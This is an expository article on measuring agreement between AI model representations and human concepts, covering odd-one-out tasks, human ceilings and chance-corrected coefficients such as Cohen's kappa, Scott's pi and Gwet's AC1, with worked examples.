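# Measuring agreement between model representations and human concepts: chance correction and the choice of baseline

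## What it means to say that a model agrees with human concepts

Cognitive scientists, neuroscientists and machine-learning researchers compare how AI models and people organise what they process. Much of this work is on representational alignment, which *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) defines as the extent to which the internal representations of two information-processing systems agree. The result is usually a single number, such as a percentage of matching answers or a correlation. That number supports the claim that a model shares human concepts only if it is higher than a baseline, the score that a model without those concepts would get. Researchers disagree about how to find the baseline, and their choice can change a score from near-perfect to zero.

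### Representations and cosine similarity

When a neural network processes an image or a word, each of its internal units takes on a numerical value, called its activation. A representation is the list of these values for one input, usually at one layer of the network. This list, which may hold thousands of numbers, is a vector, an arrow in a space with one dimension per number. A single number may not mean anything to a person, so researchers mostly study how the vectors for different inputs lie relative to one another.

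A common measure for this is cosine similarity. For two representations x and y with n entries each,

cos(x, y) = (x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + … + xₙyₙ) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

where ‖x‖ is the length of the arrow, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The result is 1 if the two arrows point in the same direction, 0 if they stand at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Doubling every entry of x changes nothing, because only direction counts.

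A toy network with three units might represent a cat as (2, 1, 0), a dog as (1, 2, 0) and a candelabra as (0, 1, 2). Each vector has length √5. The cosine similarity is 4/5 = 0.8 for cat and dog, 2/5 = 0.4 for dog and candelabra, and 1/5 = 0.2 for cat and candelabra. Cat and dog are the most similar pair, so the candelabra is the odd one out. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022) used the same procedure in *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations* to determine the odd-one-out choices of real vision networks.

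The toy example has no negative entries, so its cosines cannot be negative, whatever the three pictures show. Real networks often have layers whose outputs are never negative, so a positive similarity between two representations is weak evidence that they have anything in common.

Cosine similarity cannot compare a model with a person directly, because nobody has a matching list of activations for the person. Researchers instead compare relations between items, checking whether the items that lie close together for the model are also the ones that people treat as alike. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), for example, correlates the two systems' tables of dissimilarities between items.

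### Human data

Category labels are the simplest reference. A person sees an image and picks a name for it, and the researcher checks whether the model picks the same name. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, analysed an experiment in which people saw each image for 200 milliseconds and then chose among 16 categories such as car, dog and chair. The networks had 1,000 narrower classes, including many breeds of dog, so the researchers averaged the probabilities of all the breeds to get one value for "dog". Labels are easy to score, but they record only which category an item is put in, so two people may label every picture identically and still disagree about whether a wolf is more like a dog or a bear.

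In an odd-one-out task, a person sees three images and picks the one least like the other two, which implies that the remaining pair is the most similar. People do not have to use a rating scale in the same way as each other or know how similar two things seem to them. The answer is obvious for some triplets (cat, dog, candelabra) but not for others (knife, table, candelabra). Most current work uses the THINGS collection, for which *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations* reports 4.70 million judgments on up to 1,854 object concepts.

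Researchers can also ask people for degrees of similarity, by having them rate pairs of items on a numerical scale or arrange many items at once. In *Inverse MDS*, Kriegeskorte and Mur (2012) had participants drag icons on a computer screen until the distances between them matched how dissimilar the items seemed. Each participant did this several times with different subsets of the items, and an algorithm combined the arrangements into one table. The method yields a lot of data per person. One collection of 118 photographs, which Muttenthaler and colleagues used alongside the odd-one-out data, contains 6,903 pairs.

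Finally, annotations record where a concept occurs. People mark every place in a set of images or a text where, say, a dog appears. Researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to explain what happens inside networks, can then check whether a single unit is active in the places people marked. Because most concepts are absent from most inputs, raw agreement is more misleading with annotations than with other human data.

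### Behaviour and internal structure

All of these data record what people do, so whatever a study calls the "human representation" is inferred from choices, ratings or marks. With a model, researchers can examine the outputs, the activations or both, which leads to two different claims. Behavioural agreement means that the model's answers match people's, while representational agreement means that the internal structure behind the answers matches too.

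Two systems can produce the same output in different ways. The survey by Muttenthaler and colleagues illustrates this with two sorting algorithms. Quicksort splits a list into smaller lists and sorts those, while bubblesort repeatedly swaps neighbouring entries that are in the wrong order. Both return the same sorted list, so nobody could tell from the output which one produced it. If two systems give different answers, however, they differ in their representations, in the step that turns a representation into an answer, or in both. Geirhos and colleagues similarly treat making errors on the same images as a necessary but not sufficient condition for two systems to use the same strategy.

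A vision network can become much better at labelling objects without its similarity structure becoming more like that of people. Across the networks in the odd-one-out study, accuracy on ImageNet, a standard benchmark for classifying photographs, had almost no correlation with the share of triplets on which network and human agreed (r = 0.099).

The odd-one-out score falls somewhere between the two kinds of agreement. It compares a person's actual choice with one that the researcher usually calculates from the network's activations using the cosine rule, without the network performing the task. A different rule could give a different choice from the same activations.

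### Why a raw agreement rate misleads

Suppose people look through 1,000 images and mark a candelabra as present in 20 of them. A model that always answers "absent" agrees with them on the other 980, so its agreement rate is 98% even though it does not need to process any of the images.

Another model marks 20 images, 10 of which contain a candelabra. It misses 10 other images that contain one and wrongly marks 10 that don't, so it also agrees with people on 980 images. A model that finds half of the candelabras therefore has the same 98% agreement rate as a model that finds none.

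In 1884, Sergeant J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published the results of an experimental programme of tornado forecasts (Murphy, 1996, *The Finley Affair*). Of his 2,803 forecasts, 96.6% were correct. Within two months, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that always predicting "no tornado" would have been right 98.2% of the time. The constant forecast has the higher raw accuracy, even though it would have missed all 51 tornadoes and Finley correctly predicted 28 of them.

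The effect also occurs with events more common than tornadoes. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* gives an example in which two observers' ratings are statistically independent but still agree for 68% of the subjects.

The standard remedy is to subtract what chance would produce and then rescale:

corrected score = (observed score − chance level) / (maximum score − chance level)

The numerator of the corrected score is the observed score minus the score expected by chance. The denominator is the highest possible score minus the score expected by chance. A corrected score of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, 1 means it is as high as possible, and a negative score means it is lower than chance would give. Zegers (1991), in *Coefficients for Interrater Agreement*, gives the formula for a family of agreement measures whose maximum is 1.

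For the candelabra images the observed score is 0.98 and the maximum is 1. The chance level still needs a definition. A common one takes how often each side gives each answer and works out how often the two would coincide if the answers had nothing to do with each other. People answer "absent" 98% of the time and the constant model 100% of the time, so they coincide on "absent" in 0.98 × 1.00 = 98% of cases, and on "present" in 0.02 × 0 = 0% of cases. The chance level is 0.98, and

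(0.98 − 0.98) / (1 − 0.98) = 0.

The model that finds half of the candelabras gives the answer "absent" 98% of the time, as people do. Its chance level is 0.98 × 0.98 + 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.9608, and its corrected score is (0.98 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608), or about 0.49. The correction separates two models that have the same raw agreement rate. It also separates Finley's tornado forecasts from the constant forecast. M. H. Doolittle calculated in 1888 that Finley's forecasts had a corrected score of 0.355, while the constant forecast gets 0.

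Doolittle was not impressed by this result, arguing that Finley's percentage combined two different kinds of forecast and that correcting such a mixture for chance "merely renders their worthlessness less apparent". The objection has some merit, because a corrected score of 0.49 does not show whether a model misses candelabras or detects them where there are none. Finding that out requires the full table of hits, misses and false alarms. But the objection applies to any single number used to summarize the table, including the uncorrected percentage.

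The maximum in the formula can also be chosen in different ways. Suppose a model picks the same odd one out as people in half of all triplets, while random guessing would match them in a third. With a maximum of 1, the corrected score is (1/2 − 1/3) / (1 − 1/3) = 0.25. However, people do not fully agree with one another. If their disagreement limits even an ideal model to matching two thirds of their choices, as is roughly the case in THINGS, the maximum can be set to 2/3, and the same model scores (1/2 − 1/3) / (2/3 − 1/3) = 0.5.

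Models can score above a maximum based on human disagreement. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024) reports one setting in which human-to-human reliability was 61.92%, while models with extra training on human-like similarity data scored between 65.70% and 68.60%. If that reliability were used as the maximum, the models' corrected scores would exceed 1. This can happen, for example, when a model gives the majority's answer, which matches individual people more often than they match each other.

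### Where to put zero

The chance level is the most contentious part of the formula because nobody observes it. It depends on how "no correspondence" between model and human is defined. In *New Interpretations of Cohen's Kappa*, Warrens (2014) writes the correction as a general function and shows that different definitions of the expected agreement produce different coefficients. Finley's critics had already run into a related problem when Gilbert, the philosopher C. S. Peirce and Doolittle each proposed a way to discount lucky hits and got 0.216, 0.523 and 0.355 from the same table of forecasts.

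In an example from Zegers, two teachers grade four papers on a ten-point scale. One gives 8, 8, 9 and 9, and the other gives 8, 9, 8 and 9. A coefficient that reaches 1 only for identical grades is .997 for these grades. The chance-corrected score depends on what "no correspondence" means. If it means that each teacher keeps the same four grades but assigns them to the papers at random, the corrected score is exactly 0, because one teacher's grade for a paper does not help predict the other's. If it means that both teachers draw grades at random from the range teachers normally use, here 4 to 9, the corrected score is .936. Both scores are correct, because the teachers agree that all four papers are good but do not agree at all on which are better.

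A model and a group of people may share a habit, such as labeling nearly every image "absent", without agreeing on which images are the exceptions. Whether the shared habit counts as agreement depends on the baseline, which is the procedure or model used to calculate how much agreement to expect by chance. There are four current views on this question.

On the most permissive view, a raw agreement rate is informative enough if it is shown alongside the rate for blind guessing and the human ceiling, which is the highest score that disagreement among people allows. Muttenthaler and colleagues plot their odd-one-out results this way. If blind guessing means a coin toss between two answers, the chance level is 0.5, and the model that always answers "absent" gets a corrected score of 0.96.

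Other researchers, including Geirhos and colleagues, hold that the chance level must reflect how often each side gives each answer or gets an item right. They correct for it with a coefficient called Cohen's kappa, which gives the always-"absent" model a score of 0, as calculated above.

Other researchers define zero as the score they get after shuffling, which keeps both sets of data but scrambles which item in one goes with which item in the other. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) do this in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They call a similarity score "uninterpretable without a baseline" because common measures give positive values even for unrelated representations. Scrambling a column of answers that all read "absent" doesn't change it, so the constant model again gets 0. This matches the previous result because, as Zegers shows, the chance level in Cohen's kappa equals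 the average agreement over all possible shuffles. But shuffling also works for similarity scores, where there are no answers to count.

The remaining view is that a trained model must score higher than a randomised model, a network with the same architecture but random weights. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applied a popular method for extracting interpretable features to language models of both kinds. In many settings, the two kinds got similar scores on the standard automatic measure of how well a written description fits a feature. A random network still responds differently to different inputs, so its score can be well above what guessing or shuffling would give. To use that score as the chance level, researchers have to build the random network and run the same test on it, because no formula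 gives the score in advance.

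## The view that raw agreement, read against a human ceiling, is enough

A raw agreement rate is easy to understand. If a model picks the same odd one out as people in 54% of triplets, a reader knows what the model did without knowing any statistics. On this view, the reader needs only two more numbers: the human ceiling and the rate for blind guessing, which is one third with three pictures.

Raw agreement is also enough to rank models that take the same test, because chance correction cannot change their order. If the test has chance level c and maximum m, a model with agreement rate a has a corrected score of (a − c) / (m − c). Since c and m are constants, a higher a always gives a higher corrected score. The correction also leaves correlations unchanged. For example, the correlation between odd-one-out agreement and ImageNet accuracy stays at 0.099.

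The odd-one-out task also seems to avoid the problem of the model that always answers "absent". The possible answers are positions, such as left, middle and right, and if the experimenter shuffles the pictures, the human choice falls on each position about a third of the time. A model that ignores the pictures and picks the three positions with probabilities q₁, q₂ and q₃ then matches people at a rate of q₁/3 + q₂/3 + q₃/3 = 1/3, whatever those probabilities are.

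### The THINGS triplets

There are about 1.06 billion ways to choose three objects from THINGS, so researchers show participants unlabeled photographs for only a small sample of these triplets. Most sampled triplets have an answer from only one person, which does not show whether other people would agree.

To measure the human ceiling, Zheng, Baker and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing Interpretable Object Representations from Human Behavior*, collected 25 answers to each of 1,000 random triplets. After they removed unreliable participants, 614 triplets still had at least 20 answers. On average, 67.3% of the answers to a triplet went to its most popular choice. Muttenthaler and colleagues use a ceiling of 67.22%, with a margin of 1.04 points, also based on 25 answers to each of 1,000 triplets. A model gives one answer per triplet and can do no better than the most popular one, so no model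 can be expected to match more than about 67% of individual human choices.

Muttenthaler and colleagues get a network's choice by applying the cosine rule from the cat, dog and candelabra example. They call the resulting score "zero-shot" because the procedure involves no training on human answers, but they still have to choose a layer. For networks trained to label ImageNet photographs, they try the last two layers and report the better score, which slightly favours the networks.

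### Which vision networks agree most with people

The zero-shot scores of these networks ranged from 37.03% to 53.94%. Much of the variation came from the training objective, the quantity that training optimizes. One standard vision network, ResNet-50, scored 52.82% when trained with an objective based on cosine similarity and 45.78% when trained with label smoothing, which penalizes overconfident predictions. The two versions had almost the same ImageNet accuracy, at 77.86% and 77.63%.

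Architecture made much less difference. Inception-V1 and NASNet-L, trained with the same objective, scored 50.43% and 51.68%, although their ImageNet accuracies were 73.63% and 80.77%. Size did not help either, as VGG-11 and VGG-16, which differ in their number of layers, scored 52.04% and 52.09%.

Training data mattered more. The vision transformer ViT-B/32 scored 37.45% after training on the standard ImageNet collection and 44.74% after training on a larger version with more categories. A transformer trained on about three billion images had the highest score, 53.94%. It was also the largest network of its kind, so we can't separate the effects of data and size from its score alone. But Muttenthaler and colleagues found no relationship between the number of parameters and agreement across the ImageNet networks, and they got similar results with two collections in which people had arranged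 pictures by similarity.

Subtracting a constant from every score would not change any of these comparisons, so the raw score is good enough for studying what makes one network agree with people more than another.

A ranking can still depend on which triplets are in the test. Muttenthaler and colleagues sorted the triplets by how certain people were of the answer, which they estimated with a statistical model of human choices. On triplets with a clear answer, the VGG networks and most others trained on ImageNet got 10% to 30% wrong. CLIP networks, which learn to match images with captions, made almost no errors. Yet one CLIP network scored only 46.71% over all triplets, about five points less than VGG-16. A network can apparently match people better on the clear triplets and still get a lower total, because it loses points on triplets where people disagree. Neither the ceiling nor a chance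 correction shows this, since both apply to the total.

### What a share of the ceiling means

Raw agreement can mislead when a researcher uses it to describe how close a model is to people, because it includes matches expected from guessing. Random guessing matches people in 33.33% of triplets, which is 50% of the 67.22% ceiling. A model that scores 58% reaches 86% of the ceiling. If one third is first subtracted from both numbers, it reaches (58 − 33.33) / (67.22 − 33.33) = 73%.

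The same calculation for some of the networks that Muttenthaler and colleagues tested gives these results:

| | Agreement with people | Share of ceiling | Share after subtracting one third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind guessing | 33.33% | 50% | 0% |
| Lowest-scoring network (ViT-L/16, standard ImageNet) | 37.03% | 55% | 11% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 46.71% | 69% | 39% |
| AlexNet | 50.47% | 75% | 51% |
| Highest-scoring network (ViT-G/14) | 53.94% | 80% | 61% |

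The networks rank in the same order in every column, as the mathematical argument predicts, but the gaps between them differ. Without the subtraction for chance, the best network looks about one and a half times as close to people as the worst. With it, the best looks more than five times as close. The worst network is barely better than a guesser, which is hard to tell from the figure of 55%.

Supporters of raw scores can reply that a graph with lines for guessing and for the human ceiling shows where a score falls between the two. The graphs by Muttenthaler and colleagues do show this, but a reader who is told only that a model achieves 80% of human performance doesn't know what guessing would score.

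### Language models and their own ceilings

*Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (Du, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gave the odd-one-out task to two early chatbots. ChatGPT-3.5 received written descriptions of the objects, and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 received the photographs. Each model answered the same 4.7 million triplets that people had answered. The researchers then fitted an embedding for each model and one for people. Each embedding gives every object a list of 66 numbers, chosen so that objects the model or people treated as alike have similar lists. They tested how well each embedding predicted choices left out of the fitting. The last column of the table below is a recalculation with one third subtracted.

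| | Accuracy | Ceiling | Share of ceiling | Share after subtracting one third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 56.7% | 65.1% | 87.1% | 73.6% |
| Gemini Pro Vision | 63.4% | 73.8% | 85.9% | 74.3% |
| People | 64.1% | 67.2% | 95.4% | 90.8% |

These figures measure how well an embedding of ChatGPT's choices predicts its other choices, and likewise for Gemini. They do not measure agreement with people. A model that grouped objects consistently but in a way completely unlike people's could score just as well. The figures therefore support the claim that the models' answers have a simple structure, but not that the structure is human.

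The argument about rankings also fails here, because ChatGPT is ahead of Gemini as a share of the ceiling but behind it after the subtraction. The two models have different ceilings because each ceiling depends on how consistently that model repeats its own answers, and subtracting a constant can then change the order. The gap in either direction and the uncertainty in each ceiling are both about a point, so the data do not settle which embedding predicts better.

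To compare the models with people, Du and colleagues used every possible triplet of 48 objects. They calculated how often each system treated two objects as the more similar pair, and correlated the model's table of similarities with the human one. They then corrected for noise:

corrected correlation = r(model, human) / √(reliability of model × reliability of human)

Reliability here is the correlation between tables made from two halves of the same system's answers. If the raw correlation is 0.60 and the reliabilities are 0.90 and 0.80, the corrected value is 0.60 / √(0.90 × 0.80) = 0.71. Dividing this way adjusts for the ceiling, but a raw correlation of zero stays at zero.

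The result also depends on how researchers obtain a model's choices. For Qwen2-VL, an open model that accepts images, similarities based on its answers to the odd-one-out question correlated at 0.70 with human similarities, while those based on the cosines of its image activations correlated at only 0.42. For Llama 3.1, which works with text, the two methods gave 0.51 and 0.49. A low cosine-based score may therefore mean that the researchers looked in the wrong part of the model.

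Du and colleagues also matched the 66 dimensions of each model's embedding to the human ones. They found a correlation above 0.4 for 31 of ChatGPT's dimensions and 42 of Gemini's. These counts need their own chance level, because each dimension has 66 possible matches.

A larger comparison covers 77 open language models. Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs*, took 128 of the THINGS objects and asked each model 35,000 questions of the form "Which item is most similar to x: y or z?" They turned the answers into an embedding with 30 dimensions, then shifted, rotated and rescaled it to fit the human embedding as closely as possible. Their score is

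R² = 1 − (squared distances that remain after fitting) / (total squared variation in the human embedding)

The scores ranged from about 0.1 to 0.5. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, was the strongest predictor of a high score. Some of its advantage may come from the test itself, since a model without such training is more likely to give an unusable answer. Larger models scored higher when size was the only property considered (r = 0.45), but size was not a significant predictor once the researchers controlled for the other properties. Later training did not always raise scores. The score for a version of OLMo, an open model with seven billion parameters, rose from 0.179 before instruction tuning to 0.357 after training on preferences between answers, then fell to 0.241 after a further stage of reinforcement learning.

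R² is not an agreement rate, so these numbers cannot be compared with a guessing rate of one half or a ceiling of 67%. Unrelated embeddings also score above zero, because the fitting step rotates one set of points to match the other as closely as possible, which produces some overlap by chance. For two unrelated sets of 128 points, spread evenly in 30 dimensions, the expected R² is about 0.16. It is lower if most of the variation lies in a few dimensions, so the chance value for a particular pair of embeddings has to be calculated from the data. Without that value, a score of 0.179 could be mostly real or mostly chance. The ranking of the 77 models is more secure than any claim about how human the best of them is.

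### How researchers estimate a ceiling

The ceiling for odd-one-out choices is an average over triplets. If p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the shares of people who choose each picture in a triplet, then

ceiling = average of max(p₁, p₂, p₃)

Suppose a test has two triplets with 25 answers each. For cat, dog and candelabra, the answers split 24, 1 and 0, so the most common answer has a 96% share. For knife, table and candelabra, they split 10, 8 and 7, so the most common answer has a 40% share. The human ceiling is the average of these two shares, 68%. Some of the disagreement comes from differences between people and some from individuals who would answer differently on another day. Zheng and colleagues do not try to separate the two.

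The estimate tends to be slightly too high, because chance inflates the share of the most popular answer in a small group. If people are evenly divided over a triplet, the true largest share is 33%, but in a group of 25 it will average about 43%. With only one answer per triplet, the largest share is always 100%, so the method is uninformative.

In *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*, Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026) faced this problem because each trial came from only one participant, who picked the two pictures most similar to a central one. They grouped trials whose pictures belonged to the same ImageNet classes, which gave them several answers for some combinations of classes, and estimated the ceiling from those. Their best model predicted 68.7% of the choices. A ceiling applies only to the task and the kind of pictures used to measure it, so this result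 cannot be judged against the 67.22% ceiling from THINGS, whose participants saw no central picture.

The maximum score also depends on whether the researcher compares the model with individual choices or with the majority's choice. In the example with two triplets, a model that always gives the most popular answer matches 68% of individual choices and 100% of majority choices. Human-to-human agreement would be a lower maximum than either, because two people drawn at random would give the same answer only 63% of the time.

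In practice the ceiling for majority answers is below 100%, because a second group of people may have a different majority, especially on a triplet where the votes split 10, 8 and 7. In *More Accurate, Less Human*, a study of visual grouping, Athreya and Malladi (2026) score models against the majority choice on THINGS triplets and use a ceiling of 0.863. If chance is one third, a score of 0.60 on their test is 50% of the way from chance to the human ceiling. On a test of individual choices, where the ceiling is 67.22%, the same score is 79% of the way. A reader who knows only that both tests use THINGS would not expect this difference.

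### When guessing beats one third

The guessing rate of one third depends on the human choices being spread evenly over the positions. In the 500 triplets that Athreya and Malladi used, the majority choice was in one position 39% of the time and in the other two 31% and 30%. A model that always names the most common position would score 0.39 without using the pictures. Several small models gave the same position almost every time.

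The choice of floor has a large effect on the result. A score of 0.60 can stand for any of the following:

- 0.60 / 0.863 = 70% of the human level, with no subtraction
- (0.60 − 0.333) / (0.863 − 0.333) = 50%, with one third as the floor
- (0.60 − 0.39) / (0.863 − 0.39) = 44%, with the best fixed position as the floor

For a weak model, the choice of floor can determine whether there is any agreement to explain. SmolVLM-256M, a small model that accepts images, scored 0.382. With a floor of one third, it reaches 9% of the human ceiling, but it scores lower than a model that always picks the same position. GPT-5.5, the best of the 45 models on this test, scored 0.562, which is 65% of the ceiling if no floor is subtracted and 36% if the floor is 0.39.

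An experimenter can fix this by making the human choice appear equally often in each position. A model that always picks the same position then scores exactly one third. Choices based on cosine similarity don't have this problem because they don't depend on the order of the pictures. The floor of 0.39 is therefore an objection to particular tests, not to raw agreement in general.

Balancing positions does not help if some objects are the odd one out more often than others. *Human and machine perception of material similarities* compared GPT-4o with 18 people and found that they agreed on 47% of 1,193 triplets, which the researchers call well above the chance level of 33%. The pictures showed one shape in 32 different materials. Both people and GPT-4o treated the same six materials as very different from the other 26.

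If the triplets were a random sample, about 39% of them would contain exactly one of those six materials. Suppose a model picked the unusual material in these triplets and guessed in all the others. If people chose the unusual material 70% of the time, the model would match them in about 0.39 × 0.70 + 0.61 × 1/3 = 48% of triplets. The 70% is an assumption, but the calculation shows that a score like GPT-4o's does not require fine judgments of similarity. Picking out the six unusual materials is real agreement with people, but a model could do it without comparing the other 26 as people do.

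## The view that agreement must be corrected for how often each answer is given

A chance level of one third or one half describes a guesser who gives each answer equally often. That works for a balanced odd-one-out test but not for rare concepts, where the answer is nearly always "absent". The alternative is to calculate the chance level from how often each side gave each answer.

The coefficients used for this correction come from research on human raters, such as two doctors who diagnose the same patients. They all have the form of the corrected score with a maximum of 1, but each calculates the chance level differently. In the table below, a person and a model have each judged whether 100 images show a candelabra.

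| | Person: present | Person: absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model: present | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Model: absent | 4 | 90 | 94 |
| Total | 6 | 94 | 100 |

They agree on 92 images, so the agreement rate is 0.92. Depending on the coefficient, the corrected score is anything from 0.29 to 0.91.

### Cohen's kappa

The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed kappa (κ) in 1960. Its chance level is the agreement to expect from two raters who keep their own habits but whose answers have nothing to do with each other. Let h be the share of images on which the person says "present" and m the model's share. If the answers are independent, both say "present" on a share hm of the images and both say "absent" on a share (1 − h)(1 − m). The sum of the two is the chance level pₑ. With pₒ for the observed agreement rate,

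pₑ = hm + (1 − h)(1 − m)

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

In the table, h and m are both 0.06, so pₑ = 0.06 × 0.06 + 0.94 × 0.94 = 0.8872, and κ = (0.92 − 0.8872) / (1 − 0.8872) = 0.29. With more than two possible answers, pₑ is the sum of one such product for each answer.

For two answers, some algebra shows what drives the result. Let a be the share of images that both mark as present, d the share that both mark as absent, and b and c the shares that only the model or only the person marks as present. Then

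κ = 2(ad − bc) / [h(1 − m) + m(1 − h)]

The model that always answers "absent" has a and b both equal to 0, so it gets 0. The 90 shared "absent" answers count in favour of the model in the table only because they are multiplied by the two shared "present" answers.

### Other definitions of chance

Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, explain that κ and two older coefficients differ in how a rater is assumed to answer by chance alone. For S, which Bennett, Alpert and Goldstein proposed in 1954, that rater picks each of the k possible answers with equal probability, so the chance level is 1/k. With two answers it is 0.5, and S = (0.92 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.84. This treats blind guessing as the baseline and ignores how often the answer on either side is "absent".

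W. A. Scott pointed out in 1955 that adding answer options nobody uses also inflates S, because it lowers the chance level. If the person and the model had eight more options and never chose any of them, S would rise to (0.92 − 0.1) / (1 − 0.1) = 0.91, even though their answers would be the same.

Scott's own coefficient, π, closes the loophole by estimating the chance level from the data. The rater with no knowledge draws from the pooled answers of both sides. If p is the pooled share of "present" answers, the chance level is p² + (1 − p)². In the table, p is 0.06, the same as h and m, so π is also 0.29. π differs from κ only when the two sides give an answer at different rates.

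In 1971 J. L. Fleiss extended π to more than two raters by counting pairs. If three people judge an image and two of them say "present", one of the three pairs agrees, so the image contributes 1/3. The average over all images is the observed agreement, and chance agreement is again calculated from the pooled answers. Fleiss called the result kappa, so many studies that report "kappa" for several raters have used an extension of π.

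Klaus Krippendorff's α starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (expected disagreement)

The expected disagreement is the probability that two answers drawn at random from all the answers in the table differ. The table contains 200 answers, of which 12 are "present" and 188 are "absent", so this probability is 2 × 12 × 188 / (200 × 199) = 0.1134. The person and the model differ on 0.08 of the images, which gives α = 1 − 0.08 / 0.1134 = 0.29. For unordered categories like these, α is nearly identical to π in large samples.

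Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, defines chance agreement differently. Raters are assumed to know most of the answers and guess only on some items, and two raters can agree by chance only when at least one of them is guessing. A guess is equally likely to be "present" or "absent", so it matches the other rater's answer half the time. Nobody can observe how often the raters guess, so Gwet estimates it from how evenly the answers are split. Random guessing would produce as many "present" as "absent" answers, which means a more even split suggests more guessing. The estimated probability of a guess is 4p(1 − p), which is 1 when p is one half and 0 when everybody gives the same answer. The chance level is half of that, 2p(1 − p). For the table it is 2 × 0.06 × 0.94 = 0.1128, and the resulting coefficient, AC1, is (0.92 − 0.1128)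 / (1 − 0.1128) = 0.91.

### Why one table gives such different results

The table below shows these results. The last column gives the values from the same formulas for a model that always answers "absent", while the person still marks six images as present.

| | Chance level | Score of the model in the table | Score if the model always answers "absent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | none | 0.92 | 0.94 |
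| S | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Cohen's κ | 0.89 | 0.29 | 0 |
| Scott's π | 0.89 | 0.29 | −0.03 |
| Krippendorff's α | 0.89 | 0.29 | −0.03 |
| AC1 | 0.11 | 0.91 | 0.94 |

Because 94% of the answers are "absent", the chance level is high for κ, π and α and low for AC1. For two answers, the chance levels of π and AC1 add up to 1, because 2p(1 − p) = 1 − [p² + (1 − p)²]. As a concept gets rarer, π's chance level approaches 1 and AC1's approaches 0. We can't tell from the answers alone which is right, because a long run of "absent" could come from two raters who looked carefully and found nothing or from two who hardly looked.

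The last column is a serious problem for using S or AC1 to support the claim that a model shares a concept with people. Both give a higher score to a model that never finds anything than to one that agrees with the person on two candelabras. Gwet's analysis assumes that each rater recognizes a trait's presence as well as its absence. A model that always answers "absent" violates this assumption as much as a rater can.

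The last column also shows that correcting with κ can reverse a ranking, because κ uses a separate chance level for each model, based on how often that model gives each answer. A fixed chance level, as in the odd-one-out task, cannot change the order of the models.

### Several raters, missing answers and graded scales

In their original forms, S, π and κ compare two raters who both answer every item, and they treat all disagreements as equally serious. Real annotation projects often have five annotators who each skip some images, or a scale from 1 to 7 on which a 6 and a 7 hardly disagree. The extensions differ in what they allow:

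| | More than two raters | Missing answers | Graded scales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's κ | no, though others have extended it | no | yes, as weighted κ |
| Fleiss' kappa | yes | no, each item needs the same number of answers | no |
| Krippendorff's α | yes | yes | yes |
| AC1 | yes | no, in the 2008 version | yes, as AC2 |

Software has since made these distinctions less strict. *Computing Chance-Corrected Agreement Coefficients (CAC)* (Gwet, 2019) describes a package that calculates versions of κ, Fleiss' kappa, α, AC1 and a coefficient equivalent to S for two or more raters, with a choice of weights.

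Weights represent how serious each disagreement is. In an example from Artstein and Poesio, two people sort 100 utterances into statements, requests for information and checks, and they agree on 88. Six of the disagreements are between a statement and a request, and the other six are between a request and a check. If every disagreement counts fully, κ is 0.801. If a check counts as halfway between the other two categories, weighted κ and α are both 0.816. The researcher chooses the weights, and a different set would have given a different score for the same answers.

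### When the two sides have different habits

A common objection to κ is that it can rise when the raters' rates of giving each answer move further apart, even if they agree equally often. Suppose a person and a model agree on "present" for 30 of 100 images, agree on "absent" for 30, and disagree on 40. If the disagreements split 20 and 20, each rater says "present" half the time, the chance level is 0.50, and κ and π are both 0.20. If instead the model says "present" and the person says "absent" on all 40, the person's rate of "present" is 30% and the model's is 70%. The chance level for κ falls to 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42, and κ rises to 0.31. The pooled rate is still one half, so π stays at 0.20.

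Artstein and Poesio do not think this makes κ defective. In their account, π measures agreement beyond chance for any two raters from the same pool, while κ measures it for the two raters who produced the data. They recommend π or α for testing whether a set of labelling instructions gives reproducible results, because the raters in such a test are interchangeable and differences in their habits are another source of error. They consider κ useful for judging how far to trust the answers on which two raters agree. For example, if an optimistic and a pessimistic analyst both recommend buying a share, the advice deserves more confidence than the same advice from two optimists.

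A model and a person are not interchangeable, so κ is a reasonable choice for comparing them. But a model that marks a concept present in 70 images when a person marks it in 30 may have a much broader concept, and κ removes part of that difference before measuring agreement. Reporting both rates alongside κ solves this problem and takes almost no effort. The choice between κ and π usually matters little. In an annotation study with 18 people, Artstein and Poesio found that using each annotator's own answer rates instead of pooled rates never changed α beyond the third decimal place.

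### High agreement with a low kappa

The best-known objection is the prevalence paradox, in which raters agree on nearly everything but still get a κ or π near zero. In Gwet's example, two raters judge whether each of 125 people has a trait. They agree on 118 people, or 94.4%, yet π is −0.03. Gwet calls such values "very inconsistent with the data configuration".

The paradox is sharper if the raters' skill stays the same and only the images change. Suppose a person and a model are each right about 95% of images, whether or not the concept is present, and make their errors independently. They then agree on 90.5% of the images however common the concept is. Gwet's formulas give the following scores:

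| Images that contain the concept | κ | S | AC1 | "Present" answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 95% |
| 6% | 0.49 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 55% |
| 1% | 0.14 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 16% |

Critics of κ can point to the second column, where κ has fallen from 0.81 to 0.14 even though neither rater has become worse at the task. Anyone who concluded from these numbers that the model shares the common concept but not the rare one would be wrong.

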